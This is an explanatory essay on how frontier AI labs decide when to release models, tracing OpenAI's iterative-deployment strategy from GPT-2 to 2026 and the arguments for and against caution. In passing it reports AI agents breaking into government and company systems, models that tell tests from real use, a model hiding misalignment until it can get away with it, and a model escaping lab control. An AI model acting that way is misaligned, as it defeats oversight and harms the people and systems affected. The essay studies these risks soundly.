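# Iterative deployment and caution before release: how frontier AI labs decide when to release a model

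## What are the choices between releasing a model and withholding it?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When a lab finishes a model, it must decide who gets to use it. Releasing a model means giving people outside the lab access to it, whether a few vetted organisations or the whole public. The labs disagree about how much they should know about a model before releasing it. One approach, iterative deployment, is to release successive models early, learn from how people use them, and correct the models and their safeguards as problems appear. The other, caution before release, is to withhold a model until there is positive evidence that it is safe enough.

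Labs have many options between withholding a model and releasing it publicly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. It presents the main tradeoff across these levels as a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risk. The stages below follow the same gradient but start earlier, while the model is still in training.

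| Stage | Who has access | What the lab can observe | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The lab's researchers | The whole training run | Yes |
| Testing | Staff and invited outside testers | Every test and its result | Yes |
| Internal deployment | The lab's staff and its own systems | All use, if the lab monitors it | Access yes, the model's past actions no |
| Limited release | Vetted organisations or users | Requests and answers, if the lab keeps them | Access yes, past answers no |
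| General release | Anyone who signs up | The same, at far greater volume | Access yes, at a high cost to users |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Very little | No |

### From training to open weights

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes two main phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, images or sound over weeks or months. In post-training, the developers refine its behaviour with chosen examples and rewards. At this point the lab can stop the run or delete the result without anyone outside losing anything. It can also record every step, although Bengio and colleagues caution that scientists still understand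 little of what goes on inside these models. The one outside risk from an unreleased model is that somebody steals the weights, but no case had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025.

Next the lab tests what the model can do and how easily people can make it misbehave. This includes red-teaming, in which staff or hired outsiders attack the model. Most of the big labs tie the results to a frontier safety framework, a published policy on severe risks. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the lab must have stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gives the wording of many of these thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful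 help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model. They include refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), monitoring of use, and security against theft. The lab reports its tests, the risks it found and its safeguards in a system card, usually published with the model. Some researchers also want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Labs can test a model more than once. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment may take place during development, before deployment and after it, and draws on what the company learns from models already in use.

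The next option is internal deployment, in which the lab's own staff and systems use the model. This can happen well before any release, or without one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access. A lab can therefore switch off a model it has deployed internally, but doing so doesn't undo what the model has already done. Outsiders learn about such episodes mostly when the lab chooses to publish them. People also disagree about whether withholding a model means much while the lab keeps using it.

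Limited release gives access to selected organisations or vetted users. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. Users in a limited release never hold the model's weights. They send requests to a hosted copy, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Researchers call this general method structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it appeals to developers because they can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), starting with a small release also means that if the lab missed a flaw, fewer people can exploit it, and the lab can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption.

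Staged release is the wider term for opening access in steps. Labs can stage a release by model size, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, by user group, or by capability. Anthropic combined the last two in a general release in June 2026. It explained at the launch that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were one underlying model under two names. Fable went to everyone, with classifiers that passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model. Mythos went to the vetted group with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Asking whether a lab has released a model is therefore slightly misleading, because the same weights can be in limited and general release at once, with different safeguards.

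A lab with millions of users can still learn a good deal about how they use a model if it keeps records. Anthropic began to require that all traffic on these models, including that of business customers, be retained for 30 days, because some attacks are spread over many requests and can't be detected from any single one. A lab can also still withdraw a model after release. On 12 June 2026 the US government, which apparently believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would comply by disabling both models for every customer, and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Access returned on 1 July. Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable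 AI models* (2026) had reported the evening before that it would.

A lab can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't take back the output the model has already produced. If the model has revealed a software flaw to users, they will still know about it after the shutdown. Competitors can also train their own model on the original's answers, a technique known as distillation, and shutting down the original doesn't affect the copy.

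In the last stage, the lab publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and change them. Bengio and colleagues note that this lets researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars study a strong model, adapt it to a neglected language, or use it without sending private data to a company. But the lab no longer sees what people do with the model, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Websites that host the files can delete them, but this deters few people besides casual users. If the lab releases a corrected version, nobody has to install it. The 2024 paper on risk management therefore recommends that developers offer a model through an API first and publish the weights later only if they are confident that it poses minimal systemic risk. Many models never reach this stage. Anthropic only hosts its Claude models,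 while OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2.

### Three kinds of harm

How much a delay helps depends on the type of harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, divides possible failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Bengio and colleagues use a similar division.

Misuse means using a model to do harm, such as breaking into computers or developing a weapon. Withholding a model prevents misuse directly, because people can't misuse a model they can't access. It also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get an equally good tool. Withholding helps less if a comparable model is already on the market, because the new model then has little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models already pose. Anthropic used this reasoning to defend Fable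 in June, arguing that its safeguards brought the risks down to about the level of models already in use across the industry. The argument is fair for any single release, but much less reassuring if every lab makes it for every release. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Delaying release works differently here because a misaligned model can cause trouble without any outsider, on the lab's own computers, during testing or internal deployment. Withholding the model usefully limits where it can act, but the fault remains until someone finds and corrects it. Finding it may require watching the model do real work. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from actual use, so good behaviour under test has become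 weaker evidence than it was.

The hardest harms to account for in a release decision are slow social ones, such as lost jobs, weaker critical thinking among people who lean on AI, and loneliness among some users of companion chatbots. No test before release can measure these well, because they come from millions of people using many models over years. Bengio and colleagues found no overall effect on employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. One lab's delay would barely affect such a trend, while a delay by all labs would postpone it, which would help only if schools, employers and governments used the time. Supporters of early release argue instead that society adapts best to small, steady changes that it can see.

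### The two positions

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that nobody can work out in advance how a powerful model will behave when millions of people use it. They say today's models are weak enough for society to survive their mistakes, so labs should release them and learn from those mistakes before the stakes rise. As OpenAI puts it, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Supporters of caution argue that learning from mistakes works only when the mistakes are recoverable. They point out that nobody knows beforehand which model will be the first to make an unrecoverable one, and that a test that finds no danger may have been a poor test. They therefore think a company that wants to release a model should have to show that the model is safe enough.

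The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. OpenAI tests its models before release, and in the same statement it accepted that future risks might force it to restrict a model to trusted users, or to release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself. Few advocates of caution ask for proof of zero risk. METR says the frameworks are meant to keep risk at an "acceptable level". Anthropic held back a model of this class in April, then released Fable in June while stating that probably no company could achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

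The two sides disagree mainly about what the default should be when the evidence is unclear. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's 2025 statement because he thought it favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The evidence is usually unclear. During 2025, several developers tested new models and could neither show nor rule out that they would help novices to develop biological weapons. The developers released the models with additional safeguards. Someone on either side could call that decision right or reckless, depending on how well the safeguards hold.

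### Pausing release and pausing training

The choices so far concern who may use a model that already exists. A lab can also stop developing the next one, and the two decisions are easy to confuse because both are called a "pause". When a lab withholds a model, outsiders can't use it, but the lab still can, and it can also keep training a stronger successor. Pausing training delays that successor but lets people keep using the current models.

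In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that works through rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI paused because it judged that developing and testing such models inside the lab had become riskier, and withholding a release would have done little to reduce that risk.

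OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates the two decisions with two thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model still in development reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Senior staff advise on the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

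A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. Some labs promise to stop only one of the two. As of December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

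## How did early release become OpenAI's stated safety strategy?

OpenAI didn't start out with a policy of early release. In 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a short list of principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter has no rule about when to release a model to the public. Its closest statement is about publishing research. OpenAI published most of its research at the time but expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

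In its Charter, OpenAI worried that labs close to AGI would compete too hard to take adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

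The promise is very demanding as written, because a company that kept it would stop competing just when winning looked most valuable. But OpenAI had a lot of discretion in practice, since it would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It also stated that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

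### GPT-2, released in four steps

The first real test came less than a year later, on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but declined to release the full version. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights.

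OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do. It promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. In May, it updated the same post with a plan to release the rest in steps. In August 2019, MIT Technology Review described that update as a revision of OpenAI's stance, and reported that researchers were split, with some seeing a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

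| Month in 2019 | Version released | OpenAI's position at that point |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could help people deceive and abuse others at scale |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the small version, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | The full model would probably follow in a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |
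| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(OpenAI's earlier posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report on the release, says the gaps between versions were meant to leave time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside research groups did much of that work, with access to the full model while the public had none. The results were not very reassuring. In the *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found articles written by GPT-2 credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Detectors identified machine-written text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. OpenAI had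 also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

By November, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2. OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, showing that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Although other developers had released larger models since August, OpenAI completed its staged release, partly to give the field an example of the full process.

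Nobody found a wave of GPT-2 abuse, and that has shaped how people remember the episode. But it is only weak evidence that the model was harmless, because the three smaller versions had been public for just three to nine months, as open weights whose use OpenAI could barely observe. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it could not be aware of all threats. Its measurements suggested that GPT-2's text was convincing, hard to detect and easy to adapt for propaganda. OpenAI released the full version because it judged that the extra harm would probably be small, not because it had found the original fear baseless.

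Each step was also irreversible. "There's no undo button for open source," OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020). He called the decision not to open-source GPT-2 the "canonical moment" in the company's move away from publishing everything.

### GPT-3 and the move to hosted access

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened its next model, GPT-3, to a limited group of users through an API. The company gave three reasons for using an API. Selling access would pay for its research, and most small businesses could not run such large models themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by restricting access, which it could not do after publishing the weights, so it said it felt "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time.

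The early rules were strict by today's standards. Developers had to pass a review before launching an application, and OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and how they planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI also capped the length of the model's answers because it expected people to generate long misleading articles.

After two years of this, OpenAI offered its best evidence yet for learning through use. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes that it hadn't expected or that were more common than it had expected. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. In a pilot study, the caps on length had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI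 came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the bigger danger.

In the same article, OpenAI admitted that it had treated GPT-3 as an internal research project while building it, and had therefore filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy. Some of what OpenAI learned from deployment was therefore about its own lack of preparation. Still, it is hard to see how anyone in a laboratory would have predicted the medical spam. By March 2022, OpenAI was confident enough in its monitoring to have ended the waiting list for the API.

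The first author of that article was Miles Brundage, who would later become the best-known critic of how OpenAI told this history.

### ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it described the chatbot as "the latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". The company had built it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. OpenAI said lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its programming model, had helped reduce harmful and untruthful answers. It also disclosed that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes complied with harmful instructions. OpenAI asked users to report problems and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

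Unlike the GPT-3 beta, ChatGPT was free and people could try it immediately. OpenAI called it a research preview and expected a modest audience. Willison (2023), a programmer and widely read blogger, quoted reporting that many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had launched. Others had started a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced that it had reached a million users within five days.

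OpenAI kept correcting the model. But a lab that releases in small steps needs some idea of how large each step will be, and the most optimistic guess in the pool was at least ten times too low. The chatbot also affected much more than its users. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off spending on language models across the industry and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. OpenAI had no way to stop that spending, even though it could fix a bad answer in the next update.

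### The strategy of 2023

Within months, OpenAI had turned its practice into a general strategy for reaching AGI. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience running them in the real world. It argued that planning without such experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Deploying weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations in which it had "one shot to get it right". OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition would give governments time to regulate and let people decide what they wanted from AI while the stakes were fairly low.

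This document was much more cautious than its reputation suggests. OpenAI expected to become "increasingly cautious" as its systems approached AGI, and to operate as if the risks were existential, meaning that they threatened humanity's survival or future. It thought labs should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, judge a model safe to release, or withdraw one. If the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, OpenAI said, "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". But it didn't say what would count as evidence of that, and it set no deadlines for its proposals, promising only to say more about audits later that year.

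In *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023), OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and accepted that future models might need longer. It also wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," a line it quoted in later documents.

In March 2024, OpenAI still presented GPT-2 as a success for careful release in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US agency then asking about open weights. OpenAI said it had tried a staged release in 2019, had not observed significant misuse, and had gained from this "the confidence to openly release the full model weights". It also paired iterative deployment with its Preparedness Framework. It said that hosting its models had recently allowed it, with Microsoft, to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using them, which would have been impossible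 if the hackers had been running their own copies.

### The argument from continuous progress

A year later, in March 2025, OpenAI gave a different account in *How we think about safety and alignment*, justifying early release with a claim about how AI progresses. OpenAI had once imagined AGI as a sudden moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, labs could learn little about AGI from today's systems, and could only practice for it by treating weak models with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, the current system resembles the next one, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, withholding a model harms safety as well as users, because the lab loses what it would have learned from releasing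 it.

OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the old way of thinking. It originally wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quoted, that it had treated systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI later changed this to "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It also changed "didn't release" GPT-2 to "initially didn't release", which is more accurate.

Brundage, who had helped write both the February and May 2019 announcements, objected to the whole account. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for the caution. He also wrote that none of the caution had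 rested on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly.

He is right about the motive. The 2019 announcements are about spam, phishing, fake news and impersonation, and contain no argument based on a sudden arrival of AGI. In a 2024 comment, OpenAI itself had presented GPT-2 as a staged release that worked. But "100% consistent" is slightly overstated. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model without any plan to release it, and until the release became iterative in May, an observer could fairly have called this caution before release.

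The second part of Brundage's objection, which I think is the stronger, was about hindsight. According to TechCrunch's report *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he conceded that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but asked what evidence showed that the caution was disproportionate given what people knew in 2019.

A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if there is no fire. This is why Brundage objected to a burden of proof under which a company would "just keep shipping" unless it had overwhelming evidence of danger.

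Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the 2019 announcement and is now at Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the risks people forecast do tend to arrive if the forecasters understand the technology, but that they are bad at predicting when, at what scale and how severely (reproduced in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). Clark considered this a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. His observation also counts against treating one false alarm as proof that the next will be false.

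Other critics questioned the assumption of continuity from one model to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company deploys often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from earlier ones. Mowshowitz similarly argued that safeguards may work on one model and fail on the next, even if capabilities have grown smoothly. He supported iterative deployment for current models, provided labs also use it to work out when to stop.

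OpenAI had conceded part of this in the same statement. It described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems", and acknowledged that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits. The 2025 text therefore changed the default without committing OpenAI to releasing everything, and left the exceptions to the company's judgement.

### The 2026 principles beside the Charter

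On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not mention the Charter.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI that benefits all of humanity, even if others build it | The same mission, without the definition of AGI or the clause about others |
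| Power | Avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist concentration by giving everyone access and deciding key matters democratically |
| Duty | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; minimise conflicts of interest | No equivalent |
| Rival labs | Stop competing with a safety-minded project close to AGI, and assist it | No equivalent; expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
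| Safety research | Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and spread it | Make safe systems and continue work on alignment |
| Leadership | Stay at the cutting edge of capabilities | Build huge amounts of computing infrastructure and lower its cost |
| Publication | Share research, though less of it as risks grow | No equivalent |
| Release | No rule | Deploy iteratively; err towards caution when uncertain, and relax limits with more evidence |
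| Changes | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | Positions will change, and OpenAI will be open about when, how and why |

The biggest addition is the link between release and power. In 2018 OpenAI treated concentrated power as something to avoid when deploying AGI. In 2026 Altman presented wide access as the remedy. He described a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which that power is decentralised among people. On his personal blog earlier that month, he had compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should have alone (Euronews, 2026). On this view, a lab that withholds a model adds to one of the main dangers, so early release is a safety measure regardless of what the lab learns from it. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a related shift towards economic benefits and how society shares them.

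The fourth principle, resilience, extends iterative deployment to the rest of society. Altman argued that no lab can ensure a good future alone. If models make it easier to create a pathogen, for example, the world needs defences that work against any pathogen, and if models get better at hacking, defenders need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He argued that society has to contend with each level of capability in turn, and "that requires time". An advocate of caution could use the same argument to support slower releases.

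Altman did leave room for restriction. He could imagine periods in which OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning it would give users less freedom or access to better protect society. He also expected times when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is the closest the document comes to a commitment to pause, but it doesn't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Of these statements of principle, only the Charter gave a numerical threshold for when OpenAI would change course.

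In 2026, Altman wrote that the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights was "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry", but that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. This was the company's third account of the staged release in about two years. In 2024 it said the release had given it confidence, and in 2025 it described the release as part of a mistaken view of AGI. Altman now partly agrees with Brundage, because he accepts that iterative deployment began with GPT-2, but he still judges the worry by how things turned out.

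It is less clear what became of the promise to stop and assist. Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival. The company may well see it that way, but Altman did not withdraw the promise, and OpenAI kept the Charter, which contains it, on its website after publishing the new principles, which do not. OpenAI has not said which document prevails. This fits poorly with its new commitment to explain when, how and why its principles change, which should have applied first to the change Altman had just made. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported another important edit from the period, the removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement when the company restructured into a for-profit business.

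By July 2026 OpenAI was applying the principle to models it had not released. After the incident in which staff use of a long-running model exposed failures that its tests had missed, OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The phrase had described a free public chatbot in 2022, but it now covered a small, monitored trial inside the company, and the method explicitly included the ability to pause or roll back. Within weeks OpenAI was also pausing some of its training.

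## What is the argument for releasing early and correcting course?

Altman was still defending iterative deployment in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into government systems and several companies, including the open-source AI platform Hugging Face. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of his appearance at the DealBook Summit, he called the break-ins lessons and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. His answer combines several claims that need different evidence. For example, a lab may be right that using a model exposes faults its tests missed, but wrong that the users have to be the public.

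### Trial and error as a route to safety

The general argument predates AI labs. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks usually makes life safer in the long run, and that avoiding change is dangerous too. He contrasted anticipation, or foreseeing and preventing a danger, with resilience, or learning from harm and getting better at recovering. The strictest form of anticipation, which he called "trial without error", forbids trying anything new without a guarantee that no harm will follow.

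He objected to anticipation mainly because people rarely know enough to do it. In an article for Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky wrote that prevention works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse. He told Phillips, in the interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, that he had looked for important developments that anyone had predicted in his lifetime and found none. Many feared dangers also turn out to be mild or imaginary, and a society that guards against them all uses up resources it will need for dangers it didn't foresee. His example was AIDS. Nobody could have prepared a remedy in advance, but a country with a strong biotechnology industry could start looking for one.

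Wildavsky also argued that the same object usually has both benefits and harms. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but also protects people from worse illnesses. Similarly, a language model that can find flaws in software can help both people who want to repair the software and people who want to break into it.

According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky did prefer prevention when people can both predict a change and know what to do about it. But when he discussed genetically engineered organisms with Phillips, he thought society should accept a remote chance of disaster in return for large benefits in the near future. This is his closest parallel to advanced AI, but his argument applies poorly to AI because he could say that even the critics considered a disaster remote, whereas OpenAI planned in 2023 to act as if the risks of AGI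 were existential.

Short also warned that some damage may become irreversible, and that the people harmed by an error are often not those who gain from the trial. He doubted that companies' short-term interests favour the kind of learning that makes people safer. Mowshowitz similarly suspects that OpenAI releases early mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case supports the same decision for now by coincidence.

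When failures would not be catastrophic, Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety* recommended prevention for familiar technologies and resilience for unfamiliar ones. This advice leaves out the hardest case, an unfamiliar technology whose failures might be catastrophic, where people can neither foresee the danger nor count on recovering from it.

### Four claims about AI

The best-supported claim is that use exposes failures that tests miss, because users bring files, languages, tools and motives that testers may not think of. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a sepsis-prediction tool made by the software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but did much worse in hospitals. Supporters of caution also accept this claim. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* calls testing before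 deployment necessary but not sufficient, and notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch.

But a lab can also put a model to use without releasing it publicly. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model during an internal trial. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that concerns from the company's own researchers also led it to hold back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. To justify a public release on these grounds, a lab needs some reason to expect lessons that a smaller trial wouldn't provide.

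Supporters also claim that society adapts better to small steps than to a jump. OpenAI considers the steady improvement of models an advantage for safety because the world can get used to each one. This is plausible but hard to check, since nobody can compare our society with one that received the same models all at once. Delaying releases doesn't by itself make the steps larger. If a lab holds every model back for four months, the public still gets each model in turn, only later. The steps grow only if the lab skips models or keeps lengthening the delay. Prompt releases also don't give schools or regulators more time to adapt if new models arrive faster.

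The argument that defenders also get the tools depends on how quickly they can use them. A programmer who finds a flaw with a model's help can often fix it within days, and a general release reaches maintainers of small projects who might never make a lab's list of vetted users. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does. It adds that labs can more easily make a model refuse dangerous requests in biology than in cybersecurity without hindering defenders. The argument is strongest for software, but even there a limited release can give defenders a head start that they would not get from an immediate general release.

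The last claim is that wide access keeps power from concentrating in a few labs. Access lets outsiders compete with a lab and check its claims about its models. But users of a hosted model depend on the lab's permission, and sometimes on a government's. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Wide access also spreads little power if the lab keeps a much stronger model for itself.

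### When correction works

Correcting course works only if somebody notices the failure and it is small enough to survive. The lab must also be able to reverse the failure, and must correct it before a stronger model arrives.

Labs can notice some failures easily. When people used GPT-3 to write medical spam, for example, OpenAI could read their requests. A misaligned model might leave no such evidence. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that people can probably fix AI's problems as long as they can see them, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those in which this process fails. Suppose a model behaves well only because it is too weak to get away with misbehaving. Each release would go smoothly, and the lab would grow more confident each time, until a successor was capable enough to get away with it. Until then, a series of safe models would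 produce the same record, so the lab couldn't tell the two cases apart from the record alone. Correction could even make things worse if training removed the visible signs of a fault but not the fault itself.

Altman has openly acknowledged that some failures will do harm. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Most people would probably accept a wrong answer or a wave of spam, and the world has survived the agents' break-ins. They would not accept a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. Wildavsky faced a similar problem after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a letter to American Scientist, *Trial Without Error* (1979), he denied that the accident refuted his view, because accidents suggest that risk is part of life.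 But that reply would apply to an accident of almost any size, and trial and error requires small accidents to come before large ones.

A lab can reverse a release if it hosts the model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos, but not if it has published the weights. Mowshowitz points out that a sufficiently powerful model might itself prevent the lab from undoing the deployment, for example by escaping the lab's control. Switching a model off also does harm once hospitals and banks rely on it.

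The time available for correction has varied a lot. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, but as AI does more of the work of building its successors, labs will find it harder to take that long. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks may be enough to fix a known fault, but it is very little time to discover others. By comparison, OpenAI's published lessons from GPT-3 drew on almost two years of use.

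### The case against delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment* applies the argument for early release to models that can do AI research. It recommends that labs delay public release only if they also slow development and their own use of the model. When the essay appeared in late June 2026, Anthropic had been using the first version of Claude Mythos internally for four months, and the public still couldn't use it.

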